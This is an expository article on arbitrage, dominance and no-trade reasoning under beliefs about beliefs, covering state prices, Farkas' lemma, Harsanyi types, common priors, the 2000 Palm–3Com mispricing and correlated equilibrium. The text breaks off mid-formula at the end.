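# Dominance, arbitrage and no-trade results when traders hold beliefs about each other's beliefs

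## Arbitrage, dominance and beliefs about beliefs

Economists use arbitrage and dominance to work out what a trader can conclude without knowing the future. An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, never loses and gains in at least one state of the world. A trading strategy is dominated if some single alternative does better in every state. No-trade theorems are related results that give conditions under which rational traders have no reason to trade with one another, even though their information or beliefs differ.

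The theories of arbitrage and mutual belief developed separately. *Arbitrage from a Bayesian's Perspective* (Bhattacharya, 2022) traces the rigorous study of arbitrage to work in the 1970s by Ross, and then by Harrison and Kreps. By then, game theorists could already describe what players believe about each other's beliefs, using John Harsanyi's work from the 1960s. The two theories are connected in markets because the price of an asset depends partly on what other people will do. To know whether a gain is certain, a trader may have to ask what the others believe, and what they think everyone else believes.

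### A market with two states

Suppose a market has two dates, today and next year, and two assets. A bond costs 1 today and pays 1 next year whatever happens. A stock pays 2 next year if the firm's new product sells and 0.5 if it flops. These two outcomes are the states. In this literature, a state is a full description of everything the traders are uncertain about, which for now is only whether the product sells. Traders may hold any amount of either asset, including negative amounts. A negative holding of bonds is a loan that the trader must repay. A negative holding of stock is a short sale, in which the trader borrows a share, sells it, and next year owes the lender whatever the share pays.

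Suppose the stock costs 0.45. A saver with 0.45 to invest could buy 0.45 bonds and collect 0.45 next year, or buy one share and collect either 2 or 0.5. The share pays more in both states, so it strictly dominates the bonds, whatever the saver believes about the product and however much they dislike risk.

Subtracting the inferior holding from the superior one gives an arbitrage. The trader borrows 0.45 by selling bonds and buys a share, which takes no money of their own. After repaying the loan, the trader has 1.55 if the product sells and 0.05 if it flops. The same step works for any two holdings of equal cost. If one strictly dominates the other, buying the first and selling the second costs nothing and gains in every state. *Risk neutral measure and Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, adds an equivalent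 test, which is to look for a trade that brings in cash today and loses in no state. Here the trader borrows 0.5, buys the share and keeps 0.05. Next year the share repays the loan exactly if the product flops, and leaves 1.5 if it sells.

At this price the bond saver's holding is dominated, and in a market without frictions this means that every other holding is dominated too. Adding the arbitrage to any portfolio gives a better result in both states at the same cost. Dybvig and Ross (2003) use this in the handbook chapter *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* to show that no trader who prefers more to less can have a best portfolio while an arbitrage exists.

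The word "dominated" needs two qualifications, the first of which concerns ties. If the stock costs exactly 0.5, a saver with 0.5 can buy half a bond, which pays 0.5 in both states, or a share, which pays 2 or 0.5. The share pays more in one state and the same in the other, which economists call weak dominance. An arbitrage still exists, because a trader can borrow 0.5, buy the share and end with 1.5 or nothing, but the gain is no longer certain.

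The other qualification is that the same alternative must do better in every state. Suppose the stock costs 1 and a saver puts 1 into a bond. If the product sells, the saver would have done better with a share, which pays 2. If it flops, the saver would have done better by selling a share short and buying two bonds, which costs 1 and pays 1.5 in that state. The saver will therefore regret buying the bond in either state. But neither alternative dominates the bond, because the share pays less than the bond if the product flops, and the short-sale portfolio pays nothing if it sells.

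### State prices

This market has no arbitrage at a stock price of 1. A portfolio of *x* bonds and *y* shares costs *x* + *y*. It pays *x* + 2*y* if the product sells and *x* + 0.5*y* if it flops. With weights of 1/3 on the first payoff and 2/3 on the second, the average payoff is *x* + *y*, which equals the cost. If a portfolio costs nothing, the weighted average of its payoffs is therefore zero, so if one payoff is positive, the other must be negative.

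The weights 1/3 and 2/3 are state prices, where a state price is today's price of one unit of money paid only if a given state occurs. Traders can build such a claim from the bond and the stock. For example, a trader can borrow 1/3 and buy two thirds of a share for 2/3, at a net cost of 1/3. This pays 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 if the product sells and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 if it flops. An option to buy the share next year for 1 has the same payoffs, so it must also cost 1/3. Calculating this price doesn't require an opinion on whether the product will sell.

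For any stock price *S*, the state prices for the sale and the flop must add up to 1, the price of the bond, and 2 times the first plus 0.5 times the second must equal *S*. The state prices are therefore (*S* − 0.5)/1.5 for the sale and (2 − *S*)/1.5 for the flop.

| Price of the stock | Price of 1 paid if the product sells | Price of 1 paid if it flops | Costless trade with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
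| 0.45 | −1/30 | 31/30 | gains in both states |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | gains only if the product sells |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | gains only if the product flops |

The negative number in the top row means that a seller pays people to take a lottery ticket that can win and cannot lose. A price of zero is less absurd, but it still gives away a chance of winning for free. The HKUST notes separate the two cases in general. State prices that are all zero or more exist exactly when no holding strictly dominates another, and state prices that are all above zero exist exactly when there is no arbitrage. In the notes' example of a market with three states, a free portfolio pays 0, 4 or 16, but there is no strict dominance because state prices of 1 on the worst state and 0 on the others account for the price of every asset.

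Economists call the general result the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. In Dybvig and Ross's version, three conditions on a market with finitely many states are equivalent: the market has no arbitrage; some set of strictly positive state prices reproduces the price of every asset; and some conceivable trader who prefers more to less has a best portfolio. If a best portfolio exists, there can be no arbitrage, since adding the arbitrage would improve the portfolio. If positive state prices exist, then every affordable portfolio is worth the same to a trader who values money in each state at exactly its state price, so holding nothing is as good as anything. Proving that the absence of arbitrage implies positive state prices requires the separation argument below.

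The theorem guarantees that at least one set of state prices exists, but not that it is unique. Suppose the example has a third state, in which the product sells modestly and the stock pays 1. If the stock's price is 1, state prices of *t* for the sale, 2*t* for the flop and 1 − 3*t* for the modest result are consistent with the prices of both assets for any *t* between 0 and 1/3. The option to buy the share at 1 now costs *t*, so the absence of arbitrage implies only that its price is between 0 and 1/3.

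State prices are not anybody's beliefs, although they look like probabilities and add up to 1 in this example. Suppose one trader gives the product a one-half chance of selling and another gives it one fifth. With the stock at 1, the optimist expects 1.25 from a share and wants to buy, while the pessimist expects 0.8 and wants to sell short. Each expects to profit at the other's expense, but neither has an arbitrage, because the optimist loses 0.5 if the product flops and the pessimist loses 1 if it sells. Dybvig and Ross stress that the pricing rule depends on probabilities only through which states are possible, and on tastes only through the assumption that people want more money, though both help to determine the asset prices in the first place. The no-trade theorems concern whether two traders should act on such a difference of opinion once each notices that the other is willing to trade.

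### The separation argument

What has to be shown is that when suitable state prices do not exist, a profitable trade does. The tool is Farkas' lemma, after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. Let *A* be the table of payoffs, with a row for each asset and a column for each state, and let *b* be the list of asset prices. Then exactly one of two things is true:

either *Aq* = *b* for some *q* ≥ 0, or *hᵀA* ≥ 0 and *h·b* < 0 for some *h*.

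Here *q* is a list of state prices and *h* is a portfolio. In the left-hand case, nonnegative state prices reproduce the cost of every asset. In the right-hand case, a portfolio loses in no state and has a negative cost, so it brings in cash today. The two cases cannot both hold, because a portfolio that loses in no state has a nonnegative value at nonnegative state prices.

Geometry shows why one of them must hold, and the two-state market is small enough to draw. The horizontal axis shows the price of the bond and the vertical axis the price of the stock. If a unit of money after a sale cost 1 and a unit after a flop cost nothing, the bond would cost 1 and the stock 2, which is the point (1, 2). If the state prices were swapped, the point would be (1, 0.5). Non-negative state prices produce exactly the price pairs in the wedge between the two rays from the origin through these points. The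 pair (1, 1) lies inside the wedge, and (1, 0.45) lies just below its lower edge.

The closest point in the wedge to (1, 0.45) is (0.98, 0.49), which is 0.02 to the left and 0.04 up. If we read the horizontal part of this step as bonds and the vertical part as shares, the step is a portfolio that sells half a bond for each share it buys. This is the same trade that brought in 0.05 today and lost in neither state, so the direction from the impossible prices to the nearest possible ones gives the profitable trade.

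This works for any prices outside the wedge. The straight line through the closest point, at a right angle to the step, has the actual prices on one side and the whole wedge on the other. If some point of the wedge lay on the same side as the actual prices, moving towards it from the closest point would at first bring one nearer to (1, 0.45), so the closest point would not be the closest. The portfolio therefore has a value of at least zero at every point of the wedge, including the two corner points, where its values are its payoffs in the two states. At the actual prices its value is negative. *Farkas' lemma* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the proof for any number of assets and states. The proof needs only that the set of possible prices is convex (the segment between any two of its points stays inside it) and contains its own boundary.

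Farkas' lemma in this form yields state prices of zero or more, which rule out only strict dominance. To get prices strictly above zero, Dybvig and Ross separate a different pair of sets. The first contains every pattern of cash flows, including today's, that some trade can produce. The second contains every pattern with no negative entry and at least one positive entry. If there is no arbitrage, the sets have no pattern in common, and the plane that separates them must put a positive weight on every state.

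All of this assumes that anyone can borrow, sell short and trade any quantity at the posted prices. Suppose a share costs 2.1, while two bonds cost 2 and never pay less than the share. Anyone can see that the share is a bad purchase, but only a trader who can sell it short can profit from the mispricing. Where short selling is hard, as it was with the shares of the handheld-computer maker Palm in 2000, such a price can last. Bhattacharya therefore calls an arbitrage "tradeable" only if some participant can carry it out, and allows for the order's effect on the price.

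### Dominance when the uncertainty is another person

So far the trader has faced a product that will sell or flop. Suppose instead that Ann owns a share and can sell it now for 2 or wait. The share will be worth 3 if Bob bids for the company and 1 if he does not, so neither of Ann's choices dominates the other. Bidding leaves Bob better off by 1 whether Ann sells or waits, so for him it strictly dominates not bidding. If Ann knows this and is sure that Bob does not choose dominated actions, she can rule out the case in which he does not bid, and she should wait.

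Ann could not have reasoned this way about the product, because it has no interests from which to predict what it will do. A trader can use dominance across states of nature to discard some of her own strategies. When she is uncertain about what a person will do, she can also use dominance to rule out some of the things that might happen, but only by relying on a belief about how that person reasons.

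Under weak dominance, Ann's decision also depends on what she believes Bob believes about her. Suppose the bid in the example still gains Bob 1 if Ann waits but now makes no difference to him if she sells. Bidding is then only weakly dominant. If Bob is certain that Ann will sell, he has no reason to prefer bidding, so Ann cannot count on the bid unless she thinks he allows some chance that she will wait.

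According to Nau, decision theorists still dispute the distinction between uncertainty about nature and uncertainty about a rational opponent's actions. His own approach, set out in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025), applies the same test to individuals, players in games and whole markets: they should not behave in a way that offers an outside observer a riskless profit.

### Types

Beliefs about beliefs seem to continue without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two players who do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on a first-order expectation about player 2's payoffs, a second-order expectation about what player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, a third-order expectation about player 2's second-order expectation, and so on. Theorists call the whole sequence a belief hierarchy. In a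 market, it consists of a trader's beliefs about payoffs and actions, then about others' beliefs about these, then about others' beliefs about beliefs, and so on. Every belief above the lowest level is a higher-order belief. Harsanyi blamed the apparent infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information.

Harsanyi replaced the sequence with a lottery. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own costs. He imagined four chance events before play begins. Two fix the firms' costs and finances, and two fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the outcome of the two events that concern its own position, and both know the probabilities that govern all four. In another version, chance draws each player from a population of possible "types". A type is a piece of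 private information together with the beliefs that go with it. Each player knows their own type and has probabilities for the types of the others.

The earlier example of the product and the stock shows how this works. Ann may have heard something about trial sales, and Bob never hears anything. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| Ann hears | Product sells | Product flops |
|---|---|---|
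| nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| good news | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| bad news | 0.05 | 0.20 |

There are now six states instead of two, because a state has to describe what the traders believe as well as what the product does. Ann can tell the rows apart but not the columns, so each row is one of her information cells, a set of states that her private information does not distinguish. Bob's only cell contains all six states. The numbers in the table are the prior, the probabilities before any news arrives. A trader forms a posterior by discarding the states outside their cell and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If Ann hears good news, her posterior for a sale is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or 0.8. If she hears bad news it is 0.2, and if she hears nothing it is 0.5. Ann therefore has three types. Bob has one, and his probability for a sale is 0.5 in every state.

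Suppose Ann hears nothing. She and Bob then hold the same view of the asset, since each gives the product a one-half chance. Ann is certain that Bob's figure is one half, but Bob gives only a one-half chance to Ann's figure being one half, and a quarter each to 0.8 and 0.2. One level up, Ann is certain that Bob has these doubts about her, and Bob is certain that Ann is certain of his figure. The table determines every further level in the same way, so with Harsanyi's device nobody has to write the hierarchies down.

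### Common knowledge

Some conclusions depend on whether a fact is merely true, known to each trader, or common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Ann and Bob agree about a stock but only Ann knows that they agree, their agreement is true but not known to both. In their survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997), Bonanno and Nehring credit the formal definition of common knowledge to a 1976 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

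Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) illustrates this with a five-state example. Player 1 can tell whether the state is among 1, 2 and 3 or among 4 and 5. Player 2 can tell whether it is among 1 and 2 or among 3, 4 and 5. If the true state is 1, both players know that it is 1, 2 or 3. But player 1 cannot exclude state 3, in which player 2 would think 4 and 5 possible. So player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and this fact is not common knowledge.

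One can check whether a fact is common knowledge by starting from the true state, adding every state that some trader considers possible there, then adding every state that some trader considers possible in any of those, and continuing until no new states appear. The fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the resulting set. *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) defines common knowledge in terms of partitions, and this procedure spells out that definition. It reaches all five states in the five-state example and all six in the table above. In the table, it is therefore common knowledge that Bob's probability is one half, but never common knowledge that Ann's is.

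### The common prior

In the table, Ann and Bob reason from the same six numbers. A common prior is a single probability distribution from which every trader's posteriors could have been derived, even if the traders never shared a starting point. In Hellman and Pintér's five-state example, player 2 begins with probability 1/5 on each state, while player 1 begins with 1/6 on each of states 1 to 3 and 1/4 on each of states 4 and 5. Player 1's posteriors are the same as they would be from 1/5 on each state, so the players' posteriors have a common prior even though the players began with different priors.

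Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, turned this into a test. Each trader has a set of priors, made up of all the weighted mixtures of that trader's types, and a common prior is a distribution that belongs to every trader's set. Ann's set contains every six-number table whose "nothing" row splits evenly between sale and flop, whose "good news" row splits 80 to 20, and whose "bad news" row splits 20 to 80, whatever the weight on each row. Bob has one type, so his set contains only the table above. That table's rows split in Ann's proportions, so it is also in her set and is a common prior.

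Now suppose Bob thinks that Ann's news is worthless. He still gives her a one-half chance of having heard nothing and a quarter each for good and bad news, but he believes that the product's chances are even in every row, so his four lower entries become 0.125 each. He still values the asset at one half, and he still thinks that good news would move Ann to 0.8. He has changed his mind only about whether she would be right to move. No mixture of Ann's types produces his new table, so they no longer have a common prior. Two traders can therefore agree about the asset, and hold the same opinions about each other's opinions as before, without sharing a common prior. The separation argument applies here too, because the sets of priors are convex and may or may not intersect. Morris used Farkas' lemma to prove the theorem that links common priors to bets.

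Economists disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume a common prior. Harsanyi called beliefs that fit one basic distribution "consistent", built most of his theory on them, and later extended it to beliefs that do not fit. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give his reason for favouring the assumption, which is that apparent differences in prior beliefs should come from differences in information that the model has left out. On this view, Bob should not simply dismiss Ann's news. Either he knows something about its quality that she does not, and a fuller table should include it, or one of them has made a mistake. According to Hanson (2006), Aumann and others go further and derive common priors from common knowledge of rationality, arguing that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, but critics such as Morris and Gul find this unconvincing. In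 *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (2008), an essay that first appeared in 1995, Morris asks why economists readily let people have their own utility functions but have been so unwilling to let them have their own probabilities.

The quarrel is partly about what the table represents. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, distinguish two readings. In the first, there was an earlier stage at which nobody had any news, and the prior records what people thought then. One could have elicited it by offering them bets. Ann and Bob fit this reading if trial sales do leak out with known frequencies. In the second, there was no earlier stage. The traders just have their beliefs, the states are a device for recording their hierarchies of beliefs, and a common prior is a sign that those beliefs fit together. Most disagreements about a stock look more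 like the second case, since an optimist and a pessimist seldom remember a time when they agreed. An argument that relies on such a time needs a reason to suppose that their beliefs fit together as if there had been one.

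## Palm and 3Com in 2000: a dominated purchase that arbitrage did not remove

In the spring of 2000, investors could buy shares of the hand-held computer maker Palm directly or through its parent company, 3Com, and for about two months one way cost far more than the other. On 2 March, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm's shares to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, once the US tax authority had approved, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

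An investor who wanted Palm could therefore buy it directly, or buy 3Com and wait. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, compare the two prices using a ratio of 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so 1.525 shares cost $144.97. 3Com closed at $81.81. The implied price of the rest of 3Com, which traders call the stub, was 81.81 − 144.97 = −$63.16 a share, or about −$22 billion for the whole company. Yet the rest of 3Com was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

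The gap was public knowledge by the next morning, when CNNfn reported in *Palm gains rub off* (2000) that Lehman Brothers analysts thought 3Com should trade at $170 if Palm stayed near its first-day closing price.

### The dominated purchase

The table compares two ways of spending $144.97 at those closing prices.

| | Palm directly | Palm through 3Com |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.525 Palm shares | one 3Com share |
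| Cost | $144.97 | $81.81 |
| Cash left | none | $63.16 |
| Result if 3Com distributes its Palm shares | 1.525 Palm shares | 1.525 Palm shares, one share of the remaining 3Com, and $63.16 |
| Result if 3Com cancels | 1.525 Palm shares | one 3Com share, with Palm still inside it, and $63.16 |

If the distribution goes ahead, the 3Com buyer ends up at least $63.16 better off than the Palm buyer whatever happens to either business, because a share price cannot fall below zero. Buying 3Com therefore strictly dominates buying Palm for an investor who is sure of the distribution and means to hold until then. If 3Com might cancel, the investor also has to consider the states in which it does, where the comparison depends on what a Palm share is worth while 3Com still holds it.

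Anyone who owned Palm shares could profit from this without borrowing, by selling 1.525 of them, buying one 3Com share and keeping the difference. But investors held $2.5 billion worth of Palm's public shares at the first day's close, so many preferred the more expensive way to own Palm. Unless they changed their minds, only people who owned no Palm shares could close the gap, and they had to sell Palm short.

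### The short sale

In the arbitrage, an outsider buys one 3Com share, borrows and sells 1.525 Palm shares, and keeps the $63.16 difference. When 3Com distributes its Palm shares, the outsider uses them to repay the lender and still owns a share in the rest of 3Com.

Arbitrage was difficult because Palm shares were hard to borrow. No central market exists for borrowed stock, so a short seller has to find an owner who will lend, and most lenders are institutions. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of Palm's stock had generally agreed not to lend it straight after the sale. Individuals, who lend less readily, held much of the rest. Short sales reached 19 per cent of the publicly traded shares by mid-March, 45 per cent a month later and a peak of 148 per cent in July. They could exceed 100 per cent because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. As short sales grew,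 the stub became less negative.

Borrowing Palm shares was also expensive. Lamont and Thaler cite a fee of 35 per cent a year in July, and use option prices to estimate the cost at earlier dates. A put is a right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call is a right to buy one. A trader who buys a put, sells a call at the same fixed price and borrows the present value of that price receives cash today and owes the share's price when the options expire, which is equivalent to a short sale.

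On 17 March Palm traded at $55.25 and the stub was −$16.26. Selling Palm short through options that expired in August brought in only $43.57 a share, $11.68 less than the share price. On 1.525 shares the difference was $17.81, more than the $16.26 gap, so the trade was no longer profitable. Options that expired in November implied that a short position cost 29 per cent over eight months, which compounds to about 47 per cent a year. (Lamont and Thaler print 147 per cent, apparently because they forgot to subtract 100.) Some of the cost beyond the lending fee reflects risk, since a lender can recall the shares at any time and a short seller must post more collateral if the price rises.

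Palm was not an isolated case. Lamont and Thaler found a clearly negative stub in six of 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000. They conclude that the prices were wrong but that shorting costs left no exploitable arbitrage, apart from a few small opportunities in the options market that Lamont personally traded on at a profit.

A dominated holding therefore gives an outsider an arbitrage only if the outsider is certain that the payoffs will converge and can short the dominated asset at its quoted price, borrow it for less than the price gap, and keep the position open until the payoffs converge. Otherwise, the price will correct only if the asset's buyers change their minds.

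### Were the buyers wrong?

Economists disagree about whether Palm's buyers made a mistake. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that buying Palm directly and buying it through 3Com gave investors different assets. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them for a fee, which in the paper's data was about 25 per cent a year from 10 April to 9 May and about 50 per cent afterwards. 3Com could not lend its Palm shares, so its shareholders earned no lending fees on them. Cherkes and colleagues therefore value 3Com's Palm shares at the option-implied price for November delivery, which gives a stub of +$7.35 on 16 March.

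On the evening of 8 May 2000, 3Com announced that the tax approval had arrived early and that it would distribute its Palm shares on 27 July. The next day 3Com rose from $43.69 to $48.25, while Palm fell from $32.25 to $29.13. These changes support the view that lending fees had raised Palm's price and doubt about the distribution had lowered 3Com's. The earlier distribution left Palm's owners less time to collect fees, and the announcement ended the doubt.

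But lending fees cannot account for every buyer. When a short seller sells a borrowed share, someone else becomes its owner, so people who are not lending always hold as many shares as were originally issued. They paid the full price and collected no fee. Cherkes and colleagues accept this, and suggest that these owners doubted that the distribution would happen. 3Com's board could cancel it at its sole discretion, and in an earlier study of 84 negative stubs, the prices failed to converge in 30 per cent of cases. After a cancellation, a Palm share inside 3Com might be worth less than a traded one, for instance if 3Com's managers wasted the money that Palm earned.

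Let *p* be a buyer's probability that the distribution happens, and *d* the fraction of Palm's value that an owner through 3Com loses if it does not. Let *S* be the price of a Palm share and *S′* the price of getting one through 3Com, after subtracting what the buyer thinks the stub is worth. For an investor who values a Palm share at exactly its price, buying directly is reasonable if

(1 − *p*) × *d* ≥ (*S* − *S′*) / *S*.

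On 21 March Palm cost $48.375 and 3Com $64.11. A stub of $4 and a ratio of 1.5 give an *S′* of $40.07 and a right-hand side of 0.17. A buyer who gave the distribution a 70 per cent chance therefore had to expect a cancellation to destroy 57 per cent of the value. Cherkes and colleagues call such beliefs "far from irrational".

Doubts about the distribution plausibly explain the prices in late March, but they are a strained explanation for those of 2 March, the first day of trading and the one that made the case famous. At that day's closing prices, the same formula gives an *S′* of $51.87 and a right-hand side of 0.45, so even a buyer who expected a cancellation to destroy everything had to think it at least 45 per cent likely.

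### No dominance as a separate assumption

A theorist can exclude prices like these by assuming something about what people are willing to hold, without assuming anything about what arbitrageurs can do. The economist Robert Merton did this in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (1973), where he assumed that investors prefer more to less and deduced limits on option prices. For example, an option to buy a share cannot cost more than the share, because the owner of the share ends up with at least as much in every state. This limit holds even if nobody can sell the option short, because nobody would buy it at a higher price. If the distribution was certain, the same reasoning excludes the prices of 2 March.

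In a market with two dates and no frictions, the absence of arbitrage implies no dominance, but in models where people trade continuously it does not. Jarrow and Larsson (2014), in *Informational Efficiency under Short Sale Constraints*, credit the no-dominance condition to Merton and define it in the same form as no arbitrage. Each condition holds if no permitted trading strategy with the same starting money does at least as well as a benchmark in every state and better in some. The benchmark is keeping all one's money in the risk-free asset for no arbitrage, and buying the share and keeping it for no dominance. *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis* (2013) describes dominance as "relative arbitrage", a gain measured against an asset.

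The difference depends on which strategies are permitted. Someone who can trade at every instant and borrow without limit could guarantee a profit by doubling their stake after each loss until they won, so theorists permit only strategies whose running losses stay within some fixed limit. That also excludes some harmless-looking short sales, because a share's price may rise by any amount before it falls.

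Some price bubbles exist because of this limit. Suppose a particle wanders at random in three-dimensional space, starting at distance 1 from a fixed point, and a share's price is always 1 divided by the particle's distance from that point. The price therefore starts at 1. It can rise to any height if the particle comes close to the point, but the particle tends to drift away. The interest rate is zero. If each of the particle's coordinates moves with a standard deviation of 1 over a year, the average price at the end of the year is 0.683. A trader who starts with 0.683 and continuously adjusts a holding of shares and bonds can end the year with exactly the price of one share. Theorists call the remaining 0.317 of the share's initial price a bubble. Buying the share for 1 is strictly dominated by following the trader's strategy and keeping the 0.317 in bonds.

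The obvious arbitrage is to sell the share short for 1, buy the copy for 0.683 and keep the difference. At the end of the year the copy pays off the debt exactly. Before then, however, the share's price can exceed the copy's value by any amount, so the running loss has no limit, however small the trade. Permitted strategies must have limited losses, and none of them produces a certain gain, because the share is a fair bet from moment to moment and a trader making fair bets with limited losses never has a positive expected gain. The bubble is therefore consistent with no-arbitrage, although it violates no-dominance.

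Such a price should not last in a market without restrictions, because somebody has to own the shares and any owner would do better with the copy. In earlier work, Jarrow and Larsson proved that prices can arise from some equilibrium of unrestricted traders if and only if the prices satisfy the no-dominance condition and a slightly strengthened no-arbitrage condition. They call a market with such prices informationally efficient. An economist can therefore reject efficiency by finding an arbitrage or a dominated asset, without choosing a model of how traders value risk.

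This test can mislead where traders cannot sell short, as in many emerging markets, or in the developed markets where regulators banned short sales during the 2008 financial crisis. Jarrow and Larsson (2014) ask which prices can arise when every trader faces such a ban. At those prices, no trader can have an arbitrage that avoids short selling, but a trader exempt from the ban might have one by selling short. In one of their examples, a single trader representing the whole economy is willing to hold all the shares at prices that would give an unrestricted trader an arbitrage.

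This is surprising, because the holder could apparently add a small fraction of the arbitrage to the existing shares, selling a few of them instead of selling short. That would work for any arbitrage whose short position stays below some fixed size, so every arbitrage in the example must require unlimited short positions.

A ban on short sales also weakens the case for assuming no dominance. If a single trader's choices could account for the prices, that trader holds the share throughout, and Jarrow and Larsson show that no strategy without short sales can dominate holding it. They could not prove this in general for markets with several traders. A trader who always kept at least some fixed number of shares could replace them with the better strategy, so a dominated share can survive only if no trader always keeps such a minimum. Palm's shares did change hands quickly. In the weeks after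 the first day, reported daily trading averaged 19 per cent of the public shares, or nearly 10 per cent after halving to remove dealers' trades. Lamont and Thaler suggest that buyers who hoped to resell within days at a higher price might not have cared that buying 3Com would have got them the same shares more cheaply.

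## A game whose players can bet with an outsider on how they will play

An outsider could profit from Palm's overpaying buyers only by borrowing shares and selling them short. Most games offer outsiders no such trade. A player who picks a strictly dominated action in a two-person game earns less than they could have, but nobody outside the game gains. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) added an outsider who bets with every player, and asked which outcomes of the game would then give the outsider a riskless profit.

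### The bet behind a choice

Whatever a player believes about the others, if they choose one action over another, they must expect it to pay at least as much. They should therefore accept a small side bet that pays the difference between what the chosen action earns and what the rejected one would have earned if the others had played the same way. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the player in every outcome, an assumption Nau later dropped.

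The bet counts only if the player takes that action, so agreeing to it in advance does not reveal what they will do. Nau and McCardle imagine the outsider giving each player sealed envelopes, one for each action, with the sizes of the bets inside. After choosing, each player opens the envelope for the action they took and settles the bets.

The idea extends the work of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 defined a person's probabilities as the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. He showed that the bets a person accepts cannot add up to a certain loss if and only if some probability distribution gives each bet an expected value of at least zero. The mathematics is the same as for state prices, with accepted bets in place of assets. Nau and McCardle applied de Finetti's result to several people at once.

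### Two rounds of reasoning in one bet

In this example, Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |

For Row, Up strictly dominates Down. Neither of Column's actions dominates the other, because Left is better by 1 against Up and Right is better by 3 against Down. Right is optimal for Column if Column thinks the chance of Down is at least one quarter. But if Column is sure that Row avoids strictly dominated actions, Column should play Left. Reaching (Up, Left) therefore takes two rounds of elimination, first of Down and then of Right.

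The players' choices imply four side bets. The table shows what each bet pays the player who accepts it.

| Bet | (Up, Left) | (Up, Right) | (Down, Left) | (Down, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row takes Up over Down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row takes Down over Up | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Column takes Left over Right | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Column takes Right over Left | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The outsider can safely take the other side of Row's bet on Down, which never pays Row anything. Column's bet on Right is riskier, since the outsider wins 1 if Row plays Up but loses 3 if Row plays Down. But when Row plays Down, the outsider also wins from Row. If the outsider takes Row's bet four times and Column's bet once, the winnings from Row exceed the loss to Column.

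| Outcome | Won from Row | Won from Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (Up, Right) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (Down, Left) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (Down, Right) | 4 | −3 | 1 |

This arbitrage wins in three of the four outcomes. If the outsider took Row's bet only three times, the total at (Down, Right) would be zero, so any multiple above three works. In a game with more rounds of elimination, the outsider would need larger multiples of the bets from earlier rounds, because those bets have to cover possible losses on the later ones. The outsider does not need to know how many rounds either player has thought through, whereas in some markets a trader has to infer this from prices.

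The combined bet treats the players as a group. At (Down, Right), Column correctly predicts Row's mistake and earns 3 from the game and 3 from the side bet, and only Row pays. Nau and McCardle still count the outcome as irrational, because the two players together have lost money unnecessarily. They call an outcome "jointly coherent" if the outsider cannot win anything there from a riskless combination of accepted bets. In this game only (Up, Left) is jointly coherent.

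### Correlated equilibrium

Nau and McCardle proved that the jointly coherent outcomes of any game with finitely many players and actions are exactly those that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome from a probability distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player their own action in that outcome. Each player does best to follow this recommendation if the others follow theirs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with the game of chicken.

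| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator chooses (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left) with probability 1/3 each. If the mediator recommends Bottom to Row, Row knows that Column's recommendation is Left, and earns 7 by obeying and 6 by switching. If the mediator recommends Top, Row thinks Left and Right are equally likely, and expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by switching. Column is in the same position, so both obey and each expects 5.

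The players cannot both get 5 in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' and any randomizing is independent. This game has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and about (4.67, 4.67), and no lottery over them gives both players 5 either. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the theorem implies that the outsider can never profit from players who follow a Nash equilibrium.

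An outcome can be jointly coherent and still be bad for every player. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomize, (Bottom, Right) occurs with probability 1/9 and leaves both with nothing. The outsider cannot profit from this outcome without risk, because each player could reasonably have expected the other to give way.

In symbols, let π be the mediator's distribution over outcomes. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every pair of actions *j* and *k*,

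Σ π(*j*, *s*) × [*uᵢ*(*j*, *s*) − *uᵢ*(*k*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

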